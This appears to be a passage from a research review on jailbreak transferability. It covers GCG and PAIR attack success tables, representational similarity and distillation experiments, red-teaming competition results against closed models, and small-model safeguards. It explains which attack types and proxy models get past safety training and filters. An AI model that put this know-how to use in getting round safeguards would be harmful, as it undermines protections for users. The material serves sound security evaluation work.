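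In one example on Llama 2 7B, the two most clearly harmful words accounted for 58% of the total importance. After GCG added a 19-token suffix, the suffix accounted for 63% and the two words for 15%. On Llama 2 13B, the suffix accounted for 35% and the two words for 26%, and the model refused. The share for a readable PAIR prompt also fell, from 67% on the smaller model to 43% on the larger one.

The two Llama 2 models have the same tokenizer, so the larger one received the same tokens, and re-tokenization cannot explain why the suffix lost influence. This result comes from only one request, but Lin and colleagues also report large differences between the two models across a standard set of 520 requests.

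To test whether the suffix depends on a precise arrangement of tokens, the researchers swapped its two halves. The suffix's share of importance on the source model fell from 63% to 40%, and the model refused again. They treat this as evidence of overfitting, but swapping the two parts of the readable PAIR prompt also reduced its influence, from 67% to 49%. Order matters in ordinary language too, so sensitivity to order does not by itself show that an attack is fitted to one model.

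The transfer results suggest that overfitting is only part of the explanation. The table shows attacks built on Llama 2 7B. The success rates come from a judge that checks for refusal phrases, and a language model rated the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5.

| Target model | GCG success | GCG harmfulness | PAIR success | PAIR harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 1.4% | 1.05 | 56.2% | 1.52 |
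| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.7% | 1.05 | 67.3% | 2.42 |
| Vicuna 13B | 92.3% | 3.23 | 79.6% | 1.89 |
| GPT-4 | 27.2% | 1.80 | 85.6% | 2.16 |
| o1-preview | 43.3% | 1.53 | 72.1% | 1.77 |

The suffixes failed on the Llama 2 13B chat model but succeeded on 92.3% of requests to Vicuna 13B, which has the same tokenizer, size and basic architecture. If they failed on the chat model only because they were fitted to the 7B model's weights, they should have failed on Vicuna too. The suffixes may lose some influence on both 13B models but keep enough to work on Vicuna because its safety training is weaker.

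The success rates in the table are probably too high, especially for PAIR. More than half of its prompts counted as successes on Llama 2 13B, but the answers had an average harmfulness score of only 1.52. Lin and colleagues separately report results from a stricter test with a single query to the target.

Their own method replaces neutral words in the request so that the harmful words stand out less, rather than adding a suffix. The source model is BERT, which has a WordPiece tokenizer and no safety training, and which fills in missing words instead of continuing text. Even so, 97.7% of the attacks on GPT-4 succeeded according to the phrase-matching judge, and 63.6% succeeded when GPT-4 also had to judge the answer harmful. Attacks can evidently transfer from a source with a very different tokenizer and design, although the method may query the target several times, so some of its success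 could come from repeated tries.

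## Whether similar models share weaknesses, and whether distillation creates them

Measuring what a suffix does inside a target model can explain why an attack worked, but only after someone has tried the attack. Angell and colleagues looked for a way to predict transfer without attacking the target. They asked whether models that represent harmless text similarly are also vulnerable to the same jailbreaks, then trained some models to be more similar and checked whether transfer improved.

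### Comparing models by their nearest neighbours

Researchers can compare two models by checking which texts each model represents with similar activation vectors. For example, they can give both models the same five harmless prompts and find, for each prompt, which other prompt has the closest vector in each model. They can't compare the activations number by number, because the vectors may differ in length and the same position may mean different things in each model.

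| Prompt | Closest prompt in model A | Closest prompt in model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write a poem about rain | 2 | 2 |
| 2. Write a song about snow | 1 | 1 |
| 3. Add 12 and 30 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Multiply 7 by 8 | 3 | 5 |
| 5. List three French rivers | 1 | 4 |

The table contains seven different links, such as "from 1 to 2", and three of them appear in both models, so the similarity is 3/7, or about 0.43.

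Angell and colleagues did the same with 10,000 prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions, and each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours. They used the last template token's vector from four-fifths of the way through each network. A similarity of 0.28 means two models share about 44 of the 100 neighbours, and 0.42 means about 59. Two random lists would share about one neighbour, for a similarity of 0.005.

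The measure works for models with different tokenizers and widths, and rotating or rescaling one model's vectors doesn't affect it. The researchers chose the layer because it predicted transfer best, so the link they report may be somewhat stronger than if they had chosen the layer in advance.

### Twenty models and two million replies

The study covered seven Llama, seven Gemma and six Qwen 2.5 chat models, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. The jailbreaks came from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark that applies 33 strategies to 313 harmful requests, giving 10,329 prompts. Each model answered each prompt ten times, producing about two million replies. A single reply would have been unreliable because the judge's ten scores spanned the full range from 0 to 1 for nearly one prompt in five.

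Angell and colleagues measured transfer by how well a jailbreak's strength on the source model predicts its success on the target. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen jailbreak that works on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen one that fails on the target. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Twenty models form 380 ordered pairs, but the researchers averaged the two directions, leaving 190 distinct values.

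No highly similar pair had a low AUROC, though some dissimilar pairs had a high one. In this sample, high similarity was therefore sufficient for transfer in this sense, but not necessary. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six models are that large, so this result rests on 15 distinct pairs.

### What the correlation leaves open

In a talk about the study, Angell (2026) called the overall correlation loose and said that similarity might be a proxy for something else. Model family is an obvious candidate, because pairs from different families were less similar, and models in the same family usually share a tokenizer, a developer and much of their training data. Similarities above 0.5 were rare. The finding about highly similar pairs may therefore show little more than that models in the same family share jailbreaks. The 190 values also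 aren't independent, because each model appears in 19 of them.

AUROC can be high even when few attacks transfer. Suppose 500 of 1,000 jailbreaks are strong on the source, but only the ten strongest work on the target. The AUROC is a perfect 1, although 98% of the strong jailbreaks fail. Averaging the two directions of transfer also hides any asymmetry, such as the one Ball and colleagues found between Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5.

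A listener at the talk raised the more basic objection that a Llama model should have almost the same representations before and after refusal training, yet its refusals would be completely different. Angell replied that the correlation is more impressive because it uses similarity on harmless prompts, which is a weaker measure than similarity on harmful ones, but accepted that someone could construct a counterexample.

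Models that represent harmless text similarly may still differ in which attacks work on them. Meade and colleagues' fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 started from the same weights as Meta's chat model, so all of them probably represent harmless text similarly, though nobody appears to have measured their similarity. Adversarial suffixes transferred to some of the fine-tuned versions but almost never to Meta's model. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes the general point that two representations can match on one set of inputs and differ on others.

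The final version of the study, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, adds that jailbreaks based on a persona transfer far more often than those that encode the request in a cipher. The paper's explanation is that ordinary language exploits what models share, while ciphers exploit quirks of individual models. The tokenizer explanation predicts the same difference, because tokenizers probably disagree more about encoded text than about prose. Some models may also fail to decode the request. In an example from Angell's talk, a model given a harmful request with the vowels removed misunderstood it and gave harmless advice.

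The correlation provides little evidence about adversarial suffixes in particular, because only two of the 33 strategies use suffixes found by GCG, and both use a fixed suffix built for other models.

### Training one model on another's answers

To go beyond correlation, Angell and colleagues used distillation, which trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). They developed attacks on the student and tested them on the teacher. The student and teacher in each pair came from different model families.

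| Teacher (target) | Student (source) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
| Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 2.5 14B |

Each student was trained for one pass over the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. The training data also included 5,120 of the student's own refusals, because harmless answers alone would have destroyed its safety training. It included none of the teacher's responses to harmful requests.

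Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 in the pair with Gemma 2. In the other two pairs, it rose by 0.10 to 0.12, mostly early in training. Distillation within a family, such as from a larger Llama 3 model to a smaller one, barely changed similarity.

The researchers then selected the jailbreaks that were strong on the student. They took the teacher's best score from ten replies to each jailbreak and averaged these scores. The average rose in all three pairs at every strength threshold, though only slightly in the two smaller pairs. They also ran new GCG searches on each student before and after distillation. Suffixes built on the distilled students transferred better in every pair, with the smallest gain for the smallest student.

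In each pair, the two models kept their own tokenizers and architectures, so each model split a fixed jailbreak into the same tokens before and after distillation. If the gain in transfer is real, some of the earlier failures to transfer came from what the models had learned rather than from mismatched tokenizers. The experiment does not show how much that mismatch still reduces transfer. To find out, researchers could distil one teacher into otherwise matched students with different tokenizers, such as the models in *TokSuite*.

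The same reasoning applies to architecture, but only within narrow limits, because all 20 models are transformers that generate text from left to right. The pairs differed only in details such as width and depth. Distillation might help attacks less in transferring between a transformer and a Mamba model.

The experiment also does not show whether shared data or shared representations matter more, because training on 52,000 of the teacher's answers both gave the student data in common with the teacher and made their representations more similar.

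### What else distillation changes

The first version of the paper says the added similarity "causally improves" transfer, while the final abstract says only that distillation "systematically increases" it. The more cautious wording fits the evidence better because distillation changes several things at once.

Distillation changes which jailbreaks count as strong. Qwen 2.5 7B was originally very vulnerable to a prompt that asks the model to play an amoral character, with an average strength of almost 0.9, while Llama 3.1 8B usually refused it. After distillation from Llama, Qwen became much more resistant too. This alone would raise the measured transfer rate, because attacks that had worked on Qwen but failed on Llama would drop out of the average.

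For example, suppose 1,000 jailbreaks are strong on the student and average 0.30 on the teacher, and 313 of them use this persona and score zero on the teacher. If distillation teaches the student to resist those 313, they drop out of the set and the average rises to 0.44, although the other 687 score the same as before. The student's results now predict the teacher's better because the student has gained the teacher's resistance to the persona, not its weaknesses. This probably does not explain the largest gain, which was in the Gemma 2 pair, because Angell recalled that the persona prompt also works on Gemma 2 models.

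Distillation may also change how readily the student refuses. Training on 5,120 refusals could make it stricter, and jailbreaks that still work on a stricter student might work better on any target, whether or not it resembles the student. But *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distillation on harmless tasks made students from several families more likely to comply with harmful requests.

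*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that student models became less safe after distillation on answers from OpenAI's o1-mini, even though the training was meant to make them safer. The paper suggests that the students may have amplified small weaknesses in the teacher, but ordinary damage from fine-tuning could also explain the result.

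Style is another possible cause, at least for the GCG suffixes. The researchers disabled the student's refusals, recorded its answer to each harmful request, and searched for a suffix that would produce that answer. After distillation, the recorded answer would sound more like the teacher's. A suffix chosen to produce that wording should work better on the teacher, since Yang and colleagues found that requiring wording a model would not normally use reduces transfer. The fixed jailbreaks weren't fitted to any student's wording, so style can't explain their gain.

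Students inherit only some of their teacher's behaviour. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) gave teachers a hidden trigger that made them refuse almost every time. Students trained on the teachers' text inherited little of this behaviour, while those trained on the teachers' token probabilities could inherit much more. Behaviour related to benchmarks transferred even when the text was only sequences of numbers. If weaknesses follow the same pattern, a student trained on text should pick up a general susceptibility to personas more easily than a weakness to one specific string.

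Angell said at the talk that there was not enough evidence to tell whether the student's new resistance came from the teacher or from fine-tuning in general. Training copies of the same student on two teachers would help separate these explanations. If similarity causes transfer, attacks built on each student should improve most against that student's teacher. If attacks built on both students improve equally against both teachers, fine-tuning or stronger refusals would be the better explanation.

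### Did Vicuna inherit ChatGPT's weaknesses?

GCG's inventors suspected that their suffixes worked well on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna had been trained on conversations with ChatGPT, making it partly a distilled copy. They suggested testing this by making similar copies of GPT-4 and Claude. Angell and colleagues ran a similar test with open models as teachers, and their results make the conjecture more plausible. Vicuna might have inherited more of its teacher's weaknesses than the students in those experiments did, since its training conversations may have included ChatGPT's responses to harmful requests.

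The transfer results offer some support for the idea that distillation can pass on weaknesses. GCG suffixes optimized on Vicuna transferred better than readable PAIR prompts to GPT-3.5, but not to any other target. If Vicuna had inherited an unusual weakness from ChatGPT, GCG could have found and exploited it.

However, Vicuna's suffixes also transferred to a model unrelated to ChatGPT. In the original experiments, the better suffix succeeded nearly as often on Google's PaLM 2 as on GPT-3.5, although PaLM 2 had more chances to give a harmful reply.

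Suffixes from models other than Vicuna also worked well against GPT-3.5. In tests by Nurlanov and colleagues, suffixes from Llama 2's chat model worked better than Vicuna's, although only Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT conversations. Distillation may have helped Vicuna's attacks, but GPT-3.5's weak defences apparently explain more of the results.

Researchers could test directly whether distillation creates shared weaknesses by training two copies of one base model on different teachers' answers to the same questions, then comparing how well attacks built on each copy transfer to one of the teachers. Comparing Vicuna with Llama 2's chat model can't answer this question, because Meta's safety training may have produced a better source of attacks for reasons unrelated to distillation.

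### Why similar models can still resist the same soft prompt

Gupta and colleagues found that soft prompts rarely transfer, even between models of the same width. Such models may still have similar representations, because neighbour overlap and CKA ignore rotation, while a soft prompt depends on it. Two models could therefore have a similarity of 1 and share many text jailbreaks but no soft prompts.

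Theory gives some reason to expect this combination. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, models trained separately on different kinds of data learn the same representation up to a rotation. The proof assumes the models learn from matched pairs of observations of the same world. Chat models mostly learn by predicting the next token, so the theorem does not apply to them directly.

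*Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, a later version of the work by Gupta and colleagues, describes text as entering models through a shared tokenizer. Models within many families do share one, but the pairs that Angell and colleagues distilled shared only the string of characters. The paper's argument therefore applies better to readable jailbreaks than to GCG suffixes.

Distillation could test the theory if teacher and student had vectors of the same length, but none of the three pairs did, so a soft prompt for one model would not fit the other. If distillation gave the two models the same neighbours but left their coordinates rotated relative to each other, text jailbreaks should transfer more often while soft prompts should still fail.

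### Are all models becoming more similar?

The similarity measure comes from *Position: The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which argues that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Part of its evidence is that as vision and language models get larger, they become more similar in which items they represent as alike. Angell and colleagues think transferable jailbreaks exploit what models have in common after this convergence.

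If models' representations become more alike as models improve, we might expect attacks to transfer more often. Adversarial suffixes have instead become less successful against newer closed models. Better safety training could explain this decline even if representations are converging, so the decline does not refute convergence. It does show that we cannot predict how often an attack will work from similarity alone.

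Evidence for convergence also depends on how researchers measure it. Huh and colleagues compared each item's ten nearest neighbours in a set of 1,024. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that the trend towards greater agreement in more capable language models weakens considerably with a million items. Ten neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,024 items but the closest 0.001% of a million, so models must agree on much finer distinctions to match. Angell and colleagues used 100 neighbours out of 10,000, which is also the closest 1%, so their measure captures fairly broad similarities.

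Other similarity measures give different answers. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), as summarized in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), compared similarity scores with those expected by chance. After this correction, CKA largely stopped growing with model size, while neighbour overlap still grew. This supports Angell and colleagues' choice of neighbour overlap. But Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself can remove the trend in CKA. They also argue that neighbour overlap is a weak test of convergence, because models can share neighbours but little else.

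Architecture can affect these scores even before training. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random weights had a CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. Similarity between untrained models must come from their design and the input text. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) also warns that depth and width can distort similarity measures. Architecture could therefore explain part of the correlation across the 20 models, but not the changes during distillation, because the architectures stayed the same.

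No independent team appears to have replicated the link between neighbour overlap and jailbreak transfer. The 150 small models that Chang and colleagues trained would suit a replication, because they share a tokenizer, an architecture and a safety training method, and because Chang and colleagues have already measured how far each pair is vulnerable to the same prompts. If neighbour overlap still predicted shared vulnerability among these models, model family could not be the reason.

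## What tests on open proxy models can show about closed models

Testers can't use neighbour overlap to find which open model most resembles a closed one, because only the developer can see the closed model's activations. They can instead build attacks on an open proxy, send them to the closed model as text and count how many work.

Testing an attack from an open model on a closed one is much more informative when the attack succeeds than when it fails. If an attack built on Llama gets a harmful answer from a closed chatbot, the chatbot as tested has a weakness, no matter how little it has in common with Llama. If the attack fails, the chatbot may be robust, or the attack may have exploited something specific to Llama.

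Suppose each attack built on the proxy has a 10% chance of working on the closed model if that model is vulnerable, and no chance if it is robust. Twenty independent attacks would all fail on a vulnerable model with probability 0.9^20, or 12%. If all twenty fail, a tester who initially thought the model equally likely to be vulnerable or robust should still put the chance that it is vulnerable at about 11%.

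Real attacks are rarely independent. If the 20 attacks are four groups of five near-copies, and the copies in each group succeed or fail together, the chance that all 20 fail rises to 0.9^4, or 66%. The tester's estimate then falls only from 50% to 40%.

Even when many independent attacks fail on a closed model, they show only that it resists that kind of attack from that source model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all the prompt injections from Qwen3 VL, but about a fifth of *JailBound*'s jailbreaks from Qwen 2.5 worked on it. A tester who had tried only the injections would have missed this weakness.

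Apparent successes also need checking. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies, 1,000 attempts on a model that never complies will produce about 20 false positives. The tester can read those replies and send the same requests without the attack, so this error is easier to correct than a missed weakness.

### What lies between the text box and the model

Someone who tests a closed chatbot usually tests several defences at once. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a combination of model alignment, safeguards that block content, and monitoring. Suppose one filter stops 90% of attacks before they reach the model, the model complies with 40% of the rest, and a second filter stops 80% of the harmful replies. The measured success rate is 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.8%. A model with no filters that complied with only 0.8% of attacks would have the same measured rate, but the first model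 would be far easier to exploit if an attacker got past its filters.

Filters can also distort comparisons between attacks. A filter for improbable text stops most GCG suffixes but few readable prompts, so suffixes may seem to transfer badly when they never reached the model. The service may also put the developer's hidden instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's text. These can make the model stricter, and they change the context in which a suffix built without them has to work.

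If the provider keeps its tokenizer secret, the tester can't check whether a suffix arrived as the tokens the search chose, and so can't tell whether it failed because of re-tokenization or safety training. Sending readable attacks developed on the same proxy gives a partial check. If they work and the suffixes don't, the cause may be tokenization, but it could also be filters or overfitting to the proxy.

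A provider can also change a closed system without changing its name. According to *Algorithmic Prior Restraint*, a commentary on the filters around Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a government agency reviewed and approved the thresholds of the cybersecurity filters during the negotiations that ended the model's suspension in mid-2026. A provider can adjust such a threshold without retraining the model, so an attack that failed one month might work the next, or the reverse.

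Providers also patch the weaknesses that testers report. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before outside assessors publish them. This protects users, but a published attack success rate may then come from a version of the system that is no longer in use.

### Attacks found on open models and on closed ones

Large public competitions provide the best recent evidence, because people attack open and closed models under the same rules and the organizers can replay the successful attacks on every model. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition that the security company Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents, running on 22 models, to break their rules. Over 62,000 attempts succeeded.

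The organizers replayed 4,700 of the successful attacks on 19 models. Attacks that had beaten robust models transferred best, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, two closed models that had not been in the competition.

Tests on an open model can also underestimate how often an attack succeeds on a closed one. One template, in which the attacker only had to fill in the harmful task, succeeded in 33% of the test scenarios on the open Llama 3.3 70B and 58% on the closed Gemini 1.5 Flash.

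The late-2025 competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed allows a more direct comparison between sources. The table shows how well attacks found on different models worked when replayed.

| Model on which people found the attacks | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (closed) | at least 50% | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (closed) | over 10% | 12% to 69% |
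| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 (closed) | 1% to 5% | over 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL (open) | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on weaker models |

Someone who used only Qwen3 VL as a proxy would have found no weakness in Claude Opus 4.5. But people who attacked Opus directly succeeded in about 0.5% of 12,000 attempts and broke it in 13 of the 37 main scenarios. Successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas.

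At a 0.5% success rate per attempt, 20 independent attempts would all fail 90% of the time, and a tester would need about 600 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. A short test is therefore unreliable even with direct access to the text box.

The average replay rates are harder to interpret. Only 2.5% of the 2,679 replayed attacks, or about 67, worked on Opus. But the set included the 44 attacks that people had found on Opus itself, and at least half of those worked again. So at most about 45 of the 2,635 attacks from other models, or 1.7%, worked on Opus.

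The results for Gemini 3 Pro are a cleaner measure of transfer, because it wasn't in the competition and every attack tried on it was developed against another model. About 430 of the attacks (16%) worked. Many of them were developed against closed models, however, so an attacker with only open proxies might do worse.

A capable open model is not necessarily a good proxy. Across the competition's models, the correlation between scores on a hard science test and attack success was −0.31 and not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attackers succeeded on 8.5% of attempts against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Models in the same family share weaknesses, which suggests that an open model from the closed model's developer would be a more natural choice, where one exists.

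The type of attack also matters. Fake reasoning, text that imitates the model's own thinking, had the highest success rate of any strategy in the competition. In the replays it succeeded 27% of the time, slightly below the roughly 30% for the best strategies, including fake markup and fake conversation turns. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that models may expect their reasoning in different formats. If so, a format mismatch could weaken a readable attack much as re-tokenization can weaken a suffix, though the difference here is small.

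The competition's rates describe the models more than the commercial products built on them, because the organizers asked vendors to switch off their filters, most models ran without extended reasoning, and each replay was a single try.

Gray Swan chose to publish 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL but on none of the closed models. Anyone who reuses them to measure transfer to those closed models should therefore expect a rate close to zero. Gray Swan also gave developers the attacks on their own models and on open ones. If a newer model resists these attacks, its developer may have trained it on them.

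Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the developer Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The report also describes a three-week bug bounty for prompt injections against production agents. The bounty tests something closer to what customers use, but a failed attack doesn't show whether the model or another defence stopped it.

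In their reports, developers rely heavily on attacks aimed directly at the model. For example, Anthropic evaluated Claude Opus 4.5 with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan. A direct attacker can adjust to each refusal, which a fixed set of attacks developed on a proxy can't do.

A newer method combines the two approaches by transferring the attacking model rather than its prompts. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) describes a language model that learned to write prompt injections by practising against one frontier model and was then used, without more training, against six other targets. It transferred well, and its success rate on GPT-6 Luna was high enough to find weaknesses directly. Tests that use a fixed set of proxy-built prompts can therefore understate what an attacker could learn from a proxy. The attacking model writes new text for each task, so the result doesn't show that any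 particular prompt works on several models.

### Small models as an early warning

If attacks on a large model also work on a small one, a developer could run each prompt through the small model first and watch for harmful replies. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, published in May 2026, tested this with three large open models (Llama 3 70B, Qwen1.5 72B and Phi-3-medium) and six small ones (125 million to 1 billion parameters).

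The researchers built attacks on the large models for 50 harmful requests and counted how often both the large and the small model gave an unsafe reply. For GCG, the rate reached 88% on the best pairs. It was high when the small model was OPT-125M or SmolLM-135M, moderate for Qwen 2.5 0.5B, and much lower for the two SmolLM2 models. AutoDAN's readable prompts peaked at 53%, and most pairs were below 20%. GCG suffixes built on Phi-3-medium were among those that transferred best, while AutoDAN prompts built on it hardly transferred.

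This reverses the usual expectation that readable prompts transfer better. The models' small size may explain the result. OPT-125M is a raw language model from 2022 with no safety training, so it may continue a harmful request whatever suffix follows. A GCG prompt states the request openly, while AutoDAN places it inside a long story that a tiny model may not follow. The study mainly compared the attacks with harmless problem-solving prompts, not with the same harmful requests without the attack, so it can't show how much of the unsafe text came from the suffix.

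The reason an attack transfers matters less when the small model is used to detect attacks. In the proposed safeguard, the small model drafts 20 replies, a safety classifier checks each one, and the system rejects the prompt if the classifier flags at least four as unsafe. On average, the best version missed 57% fewer GCG attacks than a classifier that reads only the prompt, but only 8% fewer AutoDAN attacks. Both methods classified 98% of harmless prompts correctly.

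The safeguard's check took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, while waiting for the large model's full reply and then checking it took more than five minutes in the slowest case. The safeguard missed 17% fewer attacks on average than checking the full reply, but the difference varied widely between attacks and models.

The small models in the safeguard had different vocabularies from the large ones, so the alarm doesn't need a shared tokenizer. The researchers argue that this mismatch also protects the alarm. To evade it, an attacker would have to find a prompt that makes the large model comply but leaves the small one harmless, and a gradient search for such a prompt needs tokens that both models have. But the researchers didn't test this attack, and a search without gradients, such as RAILS, doesn't need a shared vocabulary.

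These results don't validate small models as proxies for closed ones. The study started with attacks that worked on large models and tested whether they also worked on small ones. A tester with a small proxy needs to know whether an attack that works on the small model will work on the large one. A small model that answered every harmful request would fail whenever the large model did, but testers couldn't use it to predict which attacks would work on the large model. The study also didn't test any closed models.

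### Testing with the developer's help

Developers can remove some of the uncertainty by letting evaluators do more than send prompts to the final model. For a June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced models, received the final model, a "railfree" version, and the model's unedited reasoning. METR used this access to measure performance on software tasks, not to test jailbreaks, but a tester with the same access could try each attack on both versions. If an attack failed on the final version but worked on the railfree one, the safeguards would be the likely reason.

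Tests on open models cannot replace direct measurements of a closed model. With access to its weights and tokenizer, an evaluator could run GCG on it, check how its tokenizer splits suffixes optimized on other models, and measure whether those suffixes reduce activation along its refusal direction.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both recently brought outside evaluators into their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, with the stated aim of closing the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. The six METR staff have company laptops and internal tools, and Anthropic can't veto what they publish. It can require them to remove information in certain narrow categories, including model architectures, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути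 «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. An evaluator could therefore learn that an architectural feature affects transfer but be unable to publish the details.

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their alignment or the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests. Neither project is about jailbreak transfer, so their results may not help answer the questions that proxy tests leave open.

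Critics say the access OpenAI gives assessors is too narrow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read internal messages. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen the relationships and that assessors can ask to speak to more staff. Talking to employees could help someone studying failed attacks, since an employee may know that a filter changed the week before.

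Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues more broadly for inside access, because tests of a finished model miss dangers that arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. Proxy tests have the same limitation, since outsiders can usually send attacks only to released models.

Proxy tests still have the advantage that any researcher can rerun a published attack and see whether it still works, without an agreement with a developer. Findings from a team embedded at a developer are harder to check. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, as saying that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter alongside access.

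### What a proxy-based report should state

A report on a test with open proxy models should name the exact source models and give each attack's success rate on its own source model. It should also name the tokenizers and, if the target's tokenizer is public, give the share of attacks that it splits into the same tokens as the source model's tokenizer. It should list results for suffixes and readable prompts in separate rows, because filters and re-tokenization affect them differently.

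Researchers should count discarded prompts and repeated replies as attempts, and group near-copies together. The RAILS success rates, for example, are based on up to 20 suffixes per request, so they are not comparable to rates for one suffix. Researchers should also identify the judge, estimate its error rate on the target's replies, and give the success rate for the same requests without an attack.

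A report on a transfer test should include the closed model's version and settings, any known filters or system prompt, and the dates of the test. Du and colleagues had far less success on GPT-3.5 than Yang and colleagues did with the same attack, and without these details nobody can tell how much of the gap came from changes to the model.

Testers who report a negative result should also report how high the success rate could still be. If 20 independent attacks all fail, the tester can exclude, with 95% confidence, only success rates above about 14%. The tester could report that none of 20 suffixes built independently on Llama 3 8B worked on the named version of the closed model that week, and that up to one in seven suffixes of the same kind might still work.
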